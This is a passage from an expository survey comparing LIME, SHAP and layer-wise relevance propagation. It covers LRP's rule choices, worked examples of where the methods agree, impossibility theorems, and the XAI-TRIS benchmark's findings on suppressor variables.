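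In LRP, the choice of rule implies a baseline at every neuron, although the user doesn't set one directly. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, derives several rules from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point using its slope there. For the basic rule, the reference point is zero activation in the layer below. The epsilon and gamma rules correspond to reference points closer to the actual activations, which the chapter gives as the reason their heatmaps are less noisy. The alpha-beta rule can be derived this way only when β = 0.

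### Why LRP is a family of methods

Early work used one rule for the whole network. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the drawbacks with a photograph of a cat and a dog. The basic rule gives a noisy map. The z-plus rule gives a clean one, but the map looks nearly the same whether the class being explained is the cat or the dog. This is because z-plus passes relevance back only through positive contributions to each neuron's activation, and most of the neurons it reaches respond to both animals. It ignores the negative weights near the output, which help separate the classes.

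Mixing rules avoids both problems. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe the common recipe:

- In the fully connected layers near the output, the epsilon rule keeps the evidence against a class, so maps for different classes differ.
- In the convolutional layers below, the alpha-beta rule suppresses the noise that builds up over many layers.
- At the input, a separate rule handles the pixels. The flat rule divides relevance equally among all inputs of a neuron, which gives a coarser map. The zᴮ rule uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can take, because normalized pixels may be negative and the alpha-beta and gamma rules assume positive inputs.

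Researchers had adopted this mix of rules because its heatmaps looked better. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested it on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and about 10,000 from Pascal VOC by measuring how much positive relevance fell inside the box around the object. They report that it improved both localization and the separation of classes. Because a heatmap can highlight the object even if the network relied on something else, they also checked whether covering the object lowered the class score more than covering the background. On average it did, so the box is a reasonable reference for where relevance should fall in these two networks, though not for every photograph.

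The best choice of rules varies with the network. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) recommends α = 2 and β = 1 for CaffeNet, but z-plus for the deeper GoogleNet, where it was more stable. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses epsilon near the output, gamma in the middle and zᴮ at the input. Samek and colleagues found that the epsilon rule worked well for a text classifier. For a network that answers questions about images, they used z-plus throughout the image part because it had outperformed a mix of rules in earlier tests. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes the need to adjust parameters and mix rules for each dataset as the main issue with these variants.

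This also makes it harder to tune LRP and LIME equally. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2023) treat γ as a separate setting for each layer and search for the values that score best on a chosen quality measure.

LRP can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. Suppose f = x₁ and both inputs are 1. If one neuron computes f from x₁ alone, z-plus gives the scores (1, 0). Now suppose the network first computes x₁ + x₂ and x₂ in two neurons, then subtracts the second from the first. The output is still x₁, but z-plus passes all the relevance to the first neuron, which divides it equally between the inputs. The scores are now (½, ½), although x₂ has no effect on the output. The basic rule gives (1, 0) for both networks. LIME and SHAP can't make this error because they use only the network's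 inputs and outputs.

In practice, the differences often come from batch normalization, a layer that rescales activations using fixed statistics from training. Before running LRP, Pahde and colleagues merge these layers into neighbouring ones, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged. They found that merging generally improves the explanations, though how much depends on the quality measure. Two studies that apply the same LRP rules to the same ResNet may therefore get different heatmaps if only one merges the layers.

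### Attention and layer normalization

The rules so far apply to neurons that add up their inputs. Some networks also multiply activations together, and there is no obvious way to divide relevance between the factors of a product. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network used for text, multiplies a signal by a gate between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal passes. Researchers have tried giving all the relevance to the signal, giving half to each, and dividing it in proportion to their values. Samek and colleagues report that giving it all to the signal, which in effect treats the gate as a fixed weight, clearly worked best on standard LSTMs.

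Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, have the same difficulty in their attention layers. For each token (a piece of text or a patch of an image), an attention layer computes a weighted average of "value" vectors from all tokens. The network computes the weights from the input too, by comparing "query" and "key" vectors and applying a softmax, so the layer multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If gradient times input assigns credit to both factors of a product, it counts the product twice. For 2 × 3 = 6, each factor gets 6, for a total of 12.

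Layer normalization causes the opposite error. It subtracts the mean of a token's activations and divides by their standard deviation, so (3, 1) and (6, 2) both become (1, −1). Because scaling all the activations together doesn't change the output, gradient times input across this layer always sums to zero, and all the relevance that enters the layer from above disappears from the total.

Ali and colleagues proposed conservative propagation as a remedy in 2022. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the method as holding the attention weights and normalization statistics fixed at their values for the given input. Attention then becomes a weighted sum of the value vectors, and relevance flows back only through those vectors. This conserves relevance but leaves part of the model unexplained, because a word that affects the answer only by directing attention to another word gets no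 relevance. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, also sends relevance through the softmax and the product of queries and keys, so such a word can receive some.

Later work has mostly refined these two approaches. Image transformers cut a photograph into square patches, which can show up as a grid in the heatmap. A 2026 method called DAVE removes the grid by averaging maps over transformed copies of the image, again with the attention weights held fixed. *Playing the Network Backward* averages over 50 copies in the same way, which raises the time per image from 0.10 to 4.93 seconds and loses most of LRP's speed.

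Binder and colleagues derived how many copies such an average needs. For z-plus with a total relevance of 1, their formula shows that 738 copies keep a pixel's average within 0.05 of its true mean with 95% probability. But a 224 × 224 image has about 50,000 pixels, so the average score per pixel is around 0.00002, far smaller than an error of 0.05. The guarantee is therefore useful for comparing rules but too loose for choosing a number of copies.

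### The backward pass as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* also describes the gradient and the alpha-beta rules in a common mathematical form. It builds on a 2025 proof by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos that the output of a ReLU network equals the value of a two-player game. The game is a walk that starts at the output neuron and moves back toward the inputs. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is decides whether to stop or go on. When the walk crosses a negative weight, the turn passes to the opponent. In equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

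In the first version of the game, the players decide only when to stop, and the sizes of the weights set the odds of each next step. An input's gradient is the weighted number of walks that arrive there on one player's turn, minus the weighted number that arrive on the other's. In the second version, the players also choose the next neuron and get a bonus for keeping their choices random. At one size of bonus, the best strategy is to pick each input with a probability proportional to its contribution. On P's positive branch, the player picks the first input with probability 6/8 and the second with probability 2/8, which are the shares in the alpha-beta rule. The parameters α and β weight the positive and negative branches, and a stabilizer ε becomes an option to leave the game.

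The two players in this game route relevance inside one network, whereas SHAP's players are the input features, so the result does not make LRP scores Shapley values.

The equivalence is exact for ReLU networks. For transformers, it holds only if the attention weights, normalization statistics and activation gates are treated as fixed. According to the paper, the same network can also be described by more than one game, and other games might be just as informative. An equilibrium therefore does not prove that alpha-beta scores are the right ones.

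The framework does allow a new test, which compares two networks by the walks they produce as well as by their heatmaps. The paper replaced an image transformer's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. The walks soon differed about as much as those of unrelated random networks. The alpha-beta heatmap changed less. After all layers were random, its rank correlation with the original was still 0.454 in absolute value, the highest of any method tested. Part of that heatmap must come from the photograph and the architecture, since the randomized network has learned nothing. Binder and colleagues attribute results of this kind to the rule's insensitivity to the size of the weights, which they describe as robustness, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to know what a model has learned.

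### What LRP needs and what it offers

LRP needs the network's weights, its activations and a rule for every type of layer. Unlike LIME and KernelSHAP, it can't explain a model that is available only through a service that returns predictions. It can explain some models other than neural networks, and Bach and colleagues applied it to image classifiers based on support vector machines, but someone has to break each new kind of model into layers and choose the rules.

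Layer-wise relevance propagation needs about one forward and one backward pass per explanation, with no random sampling. Samek and colleagues put its speed at hundreds of explanations per second on a graphics processor. For the image transformer in *Playing the Network Backward*, the alpha-beta rule took 0.10 seconds per image, while KernelSHAP with 80 superpixels took 6.71 seconds.

The same backward pass also scores every neuron between the output and the input. As *What is relevant in a text document?* explains, each layer's relevance adds up to the class score, so a researcher can stop at any layer and see which neurons contributed to the prediction. Engineers have used these scores to prune networks by removing neurons with little relevance. LIME or SHAP could also score hidden neurons if a researcher treated one of the network's hidden layers as the input, but each layer would need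 its own run. Of LRP's rules, only those used in the layers above a hidden neuron affect its score, so changing the rule at the pixels alters the heatmap but not the neuron's score.

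## What theory says about when the three agree

LIME, SHAP and LRP can give the same scores only if they use the same scale and baseline. Even then, all three are guaranteed to agree only if the model is linear and LRP uses its basic rule.

### Linear models

For example, the model f = 3x₁ + x₂ outputs 7 for the input (1, 4). In data where x₁ averages 1 and x₂ averages 2, its average output is 5.

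| Method | Score of a feature | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME on raw values | weight | 3 | 1 |
| SHAP | weight × (value − average) | 0 | 2 |
| LRP, basic rule | weight × value | 3 | 4 |

LIME ranks x₁ first, while SHAP and LRP rank x₂ first. All three are right because they measure different things. LIME gives x₁ a score of 3 because one more unit of x₁ raises the output by 3. The output is 2 above average, and SHAP attributes all of that difference to x₂ because x₁ is at its average. LRP divides the whole output of 7, assigning 3 to x₁ and 4 to x₂.

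"LIME on raw values" means adding small random amounts to the features and fitting a line to the results. Gaudel and colleagues proposed this kind of sampling because the fitted coefficients approach the gradient as the samples move closer to the input. Standard LIME uses masks instead. If a mask replaces hidden features with a baseline, a linear model's output is also linear in the mask, so an unpenalized regression with any kernel gives each feature its weight times its difference from the baseline, which is also SHAP's formula. With a baseline of zero, mask-based LIME, SHAP and basic LRP all return (3, 4).

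Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, checked part of this on a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. Over 100 test points, the gradient recovered the model's weights, while LIME and KernelSHAP recovered the weights times the inputs. This is a difference of units, which a user can undo by dividing each LIME or KernelSHAP score by the feature's value, unless that value is zero. They treat it as a failure of LIME and KernelSHAP and recommend gradient methods for continuous data.

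Other LRP rules break the agreement even here. For f = 3x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1), the basic rule and SHAP with a zero baseline both give (3, −1), but the z-plus rule gives (2, 0). Agreement also does not show that a feature is related to the target, since all three methods can give a large score to a suppressor variable, which only helps the model cancel noise in another feature.

### A model with one interaction

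One ReLU is enough to separate the methods. Let

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.8x₃

with the input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zero. The output is 1.8 at the input and 0 at the baseline. The ReLU outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both present and 0 otherwise.

**SHAP** adds the features in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. Whichever of x₁ and x₂ comes later raises the output by 1, and the earlier one adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. The third feature always adds 0.8.

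**LRP's basic rule** divides the hidden neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input and the bias contribute to its total. The neuron receives 1 from x₁, 1 from x₂ and −1 from its bias, for a total of 1. Its relevance is also 1, so the shares are 1, 1 and −1. The feature scores are 1, 1 and 0.8, and −1 stays on the bias.

**The z-plus rule** ignores the negative bias and splits the neuron's relevance equally, which gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8.

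**LIME** fits a line to the outputs on all eight masks. Suppose there is no penalty and each mask has weight rᵏ, where k is the number of hidden features and r lies between 0 and 1. These weights have the same effect as keeping each feature independently with probability p = 1/(1 + r). Adding x₁ raises the output by 1 only if x₂ is present, so x₁ scores p. x₂ also scores p, and x₃ scores 0.8.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
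|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| LRP, basic rule | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.8, with −1 on the bias |
| LRP, z-plus rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| LIME, r = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| LIME, r = 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| LIME, r = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.8 | 2.62 |

LIME ranks x₃ first when r is above 0.25, while x₁ and x₂ tie for first when r is below 0.25. For the kernel exp(−D²/σ²), where D² is the number of hidden features, this threshold corresponds to a width σ of about 0.85. Widths of 0.8 and 0.9 therefore give different top features for the same prediction.

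Which ranking is right depends on the question. If only one feature can be hidden, hiding x₁ or x₂ causes the largest drop, since either lowers the output by 1 while x₃ lowers it by 0.8. Basic LRP and narrow LIME give the right ranking for this case. If only one feature can be added to the baseline, x₃ is the best choice, because x₁ alone does nothing. SHAP averages over these situations and the ones between them, so its scores divide the total rise of 1.8 fairly but don't describe either situation exactly. Z-plus scores describe the network, showing how much of each neuron's positive input came from each feature.

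z-plus and SHAP match at this input by coincidence. They differ at (2, 1, 1), where the ReLU outputs 2. SHAP divides that into 1.5 and 0.5, because x₁ alone can now produce 1, while z-plus divides it into 1.33 and 0.67.

### How interactions separate LIME from SHAP

The same calculation works for larger interactions. Any function of masks is a constant plus a sum of terms, each of which is nonzero only when the mask keeps every feature in some group. Sarpong and Commey use this decomposition to explain why the Shapley value is unique. If a group has t features and its term equals 1 when all of them are kept, SHAP gives each member 1/t, while LIME with the weights rᵏ gives each member pᵗ⁻¹.

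| Features in the group | SHAP | LIME, r = 1 | LIME, r = 0.25 | LIME, r near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 1 |

If the model has no interactions, LIME and SHAP agree at every r, even when each feature's effect is strongly curved. If features interact only in pairs, the two methods always agree at r = 1, where every mask counts equally. No value of r works for both pairs and triples. Pairs need r = 1, but at that value LIME gives each member of a triple 0.25, while SHAP gives it 0.33.

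This assumes that LIME has no penalty, uses every mask and shares SHAP's baseline. Real runs add sampling error. LIME's image code uses a different kernel, so the exact numbers would change.

### When LRP is gradient times input

In the worked example, the basic rule gives each feature its gradient times its value, as it does in any ReLU network. Suppose the relevance of neuron j equals its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. An active ReLU's activation equals its total zⱼ, so when the rule divides the relevance by zⱼ, only the gradient is left. Multiplying this gradient by neuron i's contribution to zⱼ and summing over all j gives the activation of i times its own gradient. The output neuron's relevance has this form, so the relevance in every layer down to the input does too.

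Sarpong and Commey, who cite a 2018 proof by Ancona and colleagues for the epsilon rule, write that the equivalence fails when the network has biases. That depends on whether the program includes the bias in the neuron's total. The equivalence holds in the worked example because the total of 1 includes the bias. If a program leaves the bias out, the total is 2 and x₁ and x₂ get 0.5 each. Two programs that both offer "the basic rule" can therefore return scores of 1 and 0.5 for the same feature of the same network.

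For a ReLU network, basic LRP and gradient times input are the same method apart from this handling of biases, so a study that lists them separately counts one method twice. If the network has no biases, Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline also gives the same attributions. Scaling the input then scales the output by the same factor, so the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input.

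SHAP can still differ in such a network. For f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1), with a zero baseline, the basic rule gives 2 and −1, SHAP gives 1.5 and −0.5, and z-plus gives 1 and 0. Each pair sums to the output of 1, so completeness can't be used to choose between them.

### Explanations as local approximations

Han and colleagues describe eight attribution methods as one procedure with different settings. Each method looks for a simple model g that stays close to the real model f in some neighbourhood of the input x₀:

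g* = the g that minimizes the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) over random perturbations ξ

The loss ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g, and it must be zero if and only if they match throughout the neighbourhood. For all eight methods, g is linear and its coefficients are the scores.

In this scheme, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion all use masks and squared error, and differ mainly in how often they sample each mask. The gradient comes from adding vanishingly small noise and matching slopes instead of outputs. Integrated Gradients matches slopes along the line from zero to the input.

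The paper leaves out LRP because two networks that compute the same function can get different LRP scores, so the scores can't be an approximation of the function alone. That objection applies to the z-plus rule but not to the basic rule on ReLU networks, which fits the scheme as gradient times input. The scheme therefore covers LIME, the kernel version of SHAP, and one version of LRP that few people use on deep networks because it is noisy.

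Han and colleagues also prove a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve when approximating f over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another in which its largest error is at least d. To prove this, they take the input where the explanation's error is largest, which must be at least d, and choose a neighbourhood that includes that input.

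The table below shows the trade-off in the worked example by comparing the ReLU's output with what each explanation predicts. It leaves out x₃, which every method gets right. For basic LRP, the −1 on the bias serves as the constant term.

| | Neither x₁ nor x₂ kept | One kept | Both kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual output | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SHAP | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| LIME, r = 1 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
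| LIME, r near 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| LRP, basic rule | −1 | 0 | 1 |

SHAP is exact when both features are present or both are missing, and off by 0.5 when only one is missing. Narrow LIME and basic LRP are exact when at most one feature is missing, and off by 1 when both are. LIME with equal weights is never exact, but its error never exceeds 0.25 on any of the four combinations, and no linear explanation can have a smaller maximum error.

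The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It only guarantees that a bad neighbourhood exists, and that neighbourhood may consist of inputs nobody would feed the model. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that two methods will disagree about an ordinary photograph, or that they are equally good on the inputs someone cares about. For a linear f, d is zero and the theorem is trivial.

In an experiment in the same paper, Han and colleagues explained a neural network that predicts life expectancy, then changed the features each method ranked as least important. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and the other methods that score on the scale of gradient times input did best, meaning the output changed least. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input) did best.

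Masking can also miss a feature's effect entirely. For f(x) = sin(πx), the output is 0 at both the input x = 1 and the baseline x = 0, so mask-based LIME and SHAP both give x a score of 0, although the gradient at the input is −π.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

The theorem that Bilodeau and colleagues proved is about a specific task. A user sees only a feature's score and has to decide which of two behaviours the model shows near the input, for example whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. The theorem has four premises:

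- The attribution method is complete.
- The method is linear, which here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include any behaviour of interest near the input, continued by straight pieces farther away. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

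Under these premises, no way of reading the score can beat random guessing in the worst case. In the paper's terms, specificity (how reliably the user recognises the first behaviour) is at most 1 minus sensitivity (how reliably the user recognises the second), a bound that random guessing already reaches.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the input is x = 1 and the baseline is 0. Model A is f = x. Model B is 1.5x up to x = 0.8 and 2 − x after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives x a score of 1 in both, even though A is rising at the input and B is falling. The proof extends this to any local behaviour and any score by changing the model outside the neighbourhood until the method returns that score.

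SHAP, in its marginal version, and Integrated Gradients satisfy the premises. Bilodeau and colleagues list LIME among the methods that don't, and LRP isn't one of the methods they analyse. The two models show what that exemption is worth:

| Method | Model A (rising) | Model B (falling) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 |
| LIME with masks | 1 | 1 |
| LIME on raw values near the input | 1 | −1 |
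| LRP, basic rule | 1 | −1 |
| LRP, z-plus rule | 1 | 1 |

(For LRP, the network computes model B as 1.5 · ReLU(x) − 2.5 · ReLU(x − 0.8).)

Whether LIME has the same limitation depends on how it samples. The version that Bilodeau and colleagues define adds Gaussian noise to the input, so it can detect the slope. Mask-based LIME only compares the input with the baseline. The models in the proof have no interactions between features, and on such models unpenalized mask-based LIME gives the same scores as SHAP. The proof's counterexamples therefore apply to this version of LIME too, although it doesn't satisfy the theorem's premises.

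For LRP, the result also depends on the rule. The theorem does not apply to the basic rule, because its scores are not complete when the network has biases. Removing the biases makes the scores complete, but the network's output can then no longer bend the way model B's does, so the network is too simple for the theorem. The z-plus rule fails on this pair for the same reason as SHAP, because it assigns the whole output of 1 to the only feature.

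A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see whether the output rose and how strongly it responded, then tested whether the scores predicted this. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. On tables, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Gaussian LIME sometimes did much better, but on images every method was near random. The image tests used single pixels, though, so they are weak evidence about LIME on superpixels. Tests of small local changes also favor methods that use only the model's behavior near the input.

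The paper recommends skipping attribution for such questions and running the model on changed inputs instead. For ten features and a model whose output never changes faster than its input, it calculates that about 20,000 runs can show whether a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and over 90% sensitivity. That is a tenth of the runs in the earlier KernelSHAP example.

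*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down which functions the model could be. By that standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP scores are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. Both become informative only with further assumptions about the model.

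SHAP satisfies both requirements that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem places on methods. On the models in the proof, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give identical scores, but the user still can't answer the question with them. Surveys sometimes misstate the theorem. Sarpong and Commey, for example, write that it shows no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so that disagreement between methods is unavoidable.

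That description is closer to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which argues that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Its main premise is that equally good models can rely on different features (the Rashomon property). It therefore concerns how rankings change between good models, while LIME, SHAP and LRP can give different explanations of a single model.

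### Do the three belong to one additive class?

Lundberg and Lee placed LIME, LRP, DeepLIFT and SHAP in one class because the explanations of all four have the additive form g(z) given earlier. Sarpong and Commey repeat this and add Integrated Gradients. The methods do share this notation, but the class excludes almost nothing, because any list of n numbers plus a constant has the same form, even if the numbers are random.

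Local accuracy, missingness and consistency together single out the Shapley value. LIME fails local accuracy, as shown at r = 0.25, where its scores sum to 2.4. Basic LRP also fails it if φ₀ must equal the model's output at the baseline, because its scores in the worked example sum to 2.8 while the output rises by only 1.8. LRP satisfies local accuracy if φ₀ can include the bias, but then g predicts −1 for an empty mask, where the model outputs 0.

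DeepLIFT and z-plus scores can sum to the right total and still differ from the Shapley values. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1), DeepLIFT's standard Rescale rule gives 2 and −1, the same as basic LRP, while the Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5. DeepLIFT satisfies local accuracy and missingness, so by Lundberg and Lee's theorem it must violate consistency. The violation is easier to see with z-plus. In the earlier example, two networks both compute f = x₁, so each feature contributes the same in both, but z-plus gives x₁ a score of 1 in one and ½ in the other.

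So the uniqueness theorem does not show that LIME and LRP approximate SHAP, or that they would converge to it with more computation. To converge to SHAP, LIME would need a different kernel and no penalty, and LRP has no equivalent setting. The shared form does allow a common test, because any method's scores and constant term can be used to predict the model's outputs for masked inputs, as in the table of ReLU outputs above.

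### What a disagreement reveals about the model

Under Sarpong and Commey's principle, a disagreement between methods is informative only if their assumptions match. The worked example contradicts this principle if it is taken literally. In the example, SHAP and basic LRP share a baseline but differ in nearly everything else. They agree on x₃ and disagree on x₁ and x₂. They would agree on all three features if the model were linear, so the disagreement proves that the model is nonlinear and points to x₁ and x₂ as the features responsible.

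A second problem with the principle is that LIME and SHAP are the same method once they share every setting. Any remaining difference between them comes from sampling error or a bug, so it is not evidence about the model.

Most users want to know which feature matters more, and the principle works better for that question. The gap between 1 and 0.5 for x₁ shows only that the feature's importance depends on which other features are present. It doesn't show that either score is wrong or that x₁ should rank above x₃. Agreement between methods doesn't rule out this dependence, since z-plus and SHAP agree exactly on this model despite the interaction.

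Deep networks are practically never linear, so the methods should disagree somewhat on almost every input, and the amount has to be measured. When the cause of the disagreement matters, it is quicker to test directly for an interaction between features. In the worked example, the output is 1.8 with all features present, 0.8 without x₁, 0.8 without x₂ and 0.8 without both. If the two features acted separately, hiding both would lower the output by 2, the sum of the two single drops. It lowers the output by only 1, so four runs of the model are enough to find the interaction and measure its size.

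## Tests on tasks where the right answer is known

Theory explains why LIME, SHAP and LRP give different scores, but not which is most accurate on a trained network. Researchers test this on tasks with a ground truth, which may come from the data or the model.

The features that determine the labels in a dataset may not be the ones a model uses. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) describes data in which the labels depend only on features A and B, but C is correlated with A, and D with B. A model trained on this data could rely on C and D and still be accurate. An attribution that correctly gave C and D the highest scores would then fail a test that treats A and B as the right answer.

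Agarwal and colleagues designed their own synthetic data to avoid this. It has 20 independent features and ten well-separated clusters, each with its own set of relevant features. They prove that the most accurate possible model must use those features. The proof doesn't cover the models they trained, a logistic regression with 82% accuracy and a neural network with 90%. A logistic regression can't represent ten different sets of relevant features, because it has only one coefficient per feature.

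### The XAI-TRIS images

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2024), in *XAI-TRIS*, compared sixteen attribution methods on artificial images and concentrated on four of them: LIME, SHAP, LRP and Integrated Gradients. Each image has 64 × 64 gray pixels and contains one or two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris. The model has to sort the images into two classes, and there are four versions of the task:

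| Task | How the two classes differ |
|---|---|
| Linear | a T near the top left, or an L near the bottom right, added to the background |
| Multiplicative | the same shapes in the same places, but each shape scales the background pixels instead of adding to them |
| Moving shapes | a T or an L anywhere in the image, rotated by a multiple of 90° |
| XOR | both shapes in every image, added with the same sign in one class and with opposite signs in the other |

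Each task comes with three backgrounds: white noise, where every pixel is independent; smoothed noise, where nearby pixels have similar values; and photographs from ImageNet. That makes twelve datasets of 40,000 images each. Clark and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on all of them, and a logistic regression on the linear task. They adjusted the strength of the shapes until the models reached at least about 80% accuracy.

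The ground truth is the set of pixels that the shapes occupy. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, it includes the positions of both shapes in every image, because an empty top left corner is as informative as an L at the bottom right.

One of the measures, importance mass accuracy, is the share of the total absolute score that falls on ground-truth pixels. It closely resembles a measure from CLEVR-XAI, an earlier benchmark for image explanations (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2022). Random scores would give a value equal to the shapes' share of the image. That share is about a fifth for the two fixed shapes, including their blurred edges, and less than 2% for the moving shape before blurring.

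Another measure, based on the earth mover's distance, reflects how far the scores would have to move to land on the shapes. It separates methods poorly because a perfect explanation gets 1, while random scores average 0.7 on the moving shapes and about 0.875 on the other tasks. Both measures ignore the signs of the scores, so they don't penalize a method that treats evidence for a class as evidence against it.

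### How the three methods scored

No method was best throughout, and most performed similarly within a given task and network. Importance mass accuracy was often 0.5 or less for every method. The exceptions all came from the convolutional network on moving shapes, where LRP averaged above 0.8 on both white noise and photographs, while GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients did so only on white noise. This is LRP's clearest advantage in the study, but Clark and colleagues caution that the moving shapes were unusually easy to see. The shape made up 37.5% to 60% of the mix of shape and background, compared with 2% to 10% in the linear task.

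LIME failed in every setting, and a likely reason is that it treated each pixel as a separate feature. The paper used the default settings of Captum, a library of attribution methods, and mentions no superpixels. If each pixel was a feature, LIME's regression had 4,096 coefficients to estimate. Patches of 8 × 8 pixels would have reduced that to 64. However, KernelSHAP fits the same kind of regression, and Clark and colleagues report that the SHAP variants performed similarly, so LIME's penalty or kernel may have contributed. The result is a good reason not to run default LIME on single pixels, but it is little evidence of how LIME performs on superpixels.

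LRP also ran with default settings, without the mix of rules its developers recommend for convolutional networks. The main comparison used the GradientSHAP version of SHAP, not KernelSHAP. DeepSHAP did not clearly do better than GradientSHAP, even on the convolutional network, although its layer-by-layer calculation might seem better suited to deep models.

A Laplace filter, an edge detector that uses only the image, beat nearly all the attribution methods on the moving shapes and XOR tasks when the background was smooth, because sharp shapes stand out against a smooth background. Rawal and colleagues object to this kind of ground truth because it stays the same whichever model is being explained. Beating the edge detector is therefore a useful minimum requirement, but an attribution that fails it may still describe the model correctly.

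The results also depended on the network. Explanations of the convolutional network were better on the moving shapes, while those of the fully connected network were relatively better on the multiplicative and XOR tasks. Two models with similar accuracy could have very different heatmaps, and some of that difference may be correct, since the networks may use different pixels. Clark and colleagues allow for this by including importance mass accuracy, which doesn't penalize a method for leaving out part of a shape. It is 1 as long as all the score falls somewhere on the shapes.

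### Suppressor variables

Scores were usually worse on smoothed noise than on white noise, most clearly for the moving shapes. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressor variables, features that are unrelated to the target on their own but help a model cancel noise in another feature. For example, background pixels in a photograph may show how bright the lighting is. The lighting has nothing to do with what the object is, but a model can use those pixels to correct the object's brightness.

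A model with two features shows the problem. Let x₁ be a signal plus noise, and let x₂ be the same noise alone. The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. Suppose the signal is 1. With a baseline of zero, SHAP, basic LRP and mask-based LIME without a penalty all give the same scores:

| Noise | x₁ | x₂ | Output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
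| −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

In the second row, the only positive score belongs to the feature that contains only noise. If the noise were −20, that score would be 20. Clark and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Wilming and colleagues that many popular methods can give a suppressor an arbitrarily high score in a two-feature linear model.

Changing the variant of SHAP or LRP does not solve this. LRP's z-plus rule gives the whole output to x₁ in the first row and to x₂ in the second. If the signal and the noise are normally distributed with mean 0 and equal spread, conditional SHAP gives x₂ smaller scores of −0.25 and 0.75, but x₂ still gets three times as much as x₁ in the second row.

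In the images with smoothed noise, a pixel just outside a shape has almost the same noise as a pixel just inside it, so subtracting one from the other makes the shape easier to detect. The heatmaps for the logistic regression and the fully connected network often had halos around the shapes, as this would predict. The models also did better on these images. On the linear task, they reached nearly 100% accuracy when the shape made up 2% of the mix, compared with 88% to 90% on white noise, even though the shape there made up 3%.

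One objection is that f does use x₂. In the first row, replacing x₂ with zero changes the output from 1 to 3. An explanation of what the output depends on should therefore include x₂, and a method that omitted it would be unfaithful. The halos may likewise accurately show how the networks reached 100%.

Clark and colleagues reply that users often expect an explanation to identify features related to the target. A geneticist who sees a high score for a suppressor might choose it as a drug target, although changing it would have no effect on the disease. They also argue that faithfulness tests can't settle the dispute, because these tests reward methods for giving suppressors credit. They want future methods to either leave suppressors out or label them.

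Their warning about drug targets is sound, but they ask LIME, SHAP and LRP to separate suppressors from informative features. The three methods can't do this because the difference is in the data, not in the model, and none of them uses the target labels. Suppose x₂ were related to the target in another dataset, and training produced the same model, f = x₁ − x₂. For the same input and baseline, mask-based LIME, marginal SHAP and LRP would return the same scores as before.

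PatternNet, another method in the comparison, uses the data to estimate how each feature varies with a neuron's output. In the two-feature example, the output equals the signal and x₂ is unrelated to the signal, so x₂ gets a score of zero. PatternNet and its relative PatternAttribution handled suppressors best on the linear task but did less well on most of the nonlinear tasks, particularly when the shapes moved.

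The white-noise images test faithfulness more fairly, because their background pixels contain no information about the noise inside the shapes. A faithful method could still score low on them. The networks were trained without regularization, so they may have fitted noise in the training images and may respond weakly to thousands of irrelevant pixels. A faithful attribution would include those responses.

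### Scoring against a model's coefficients

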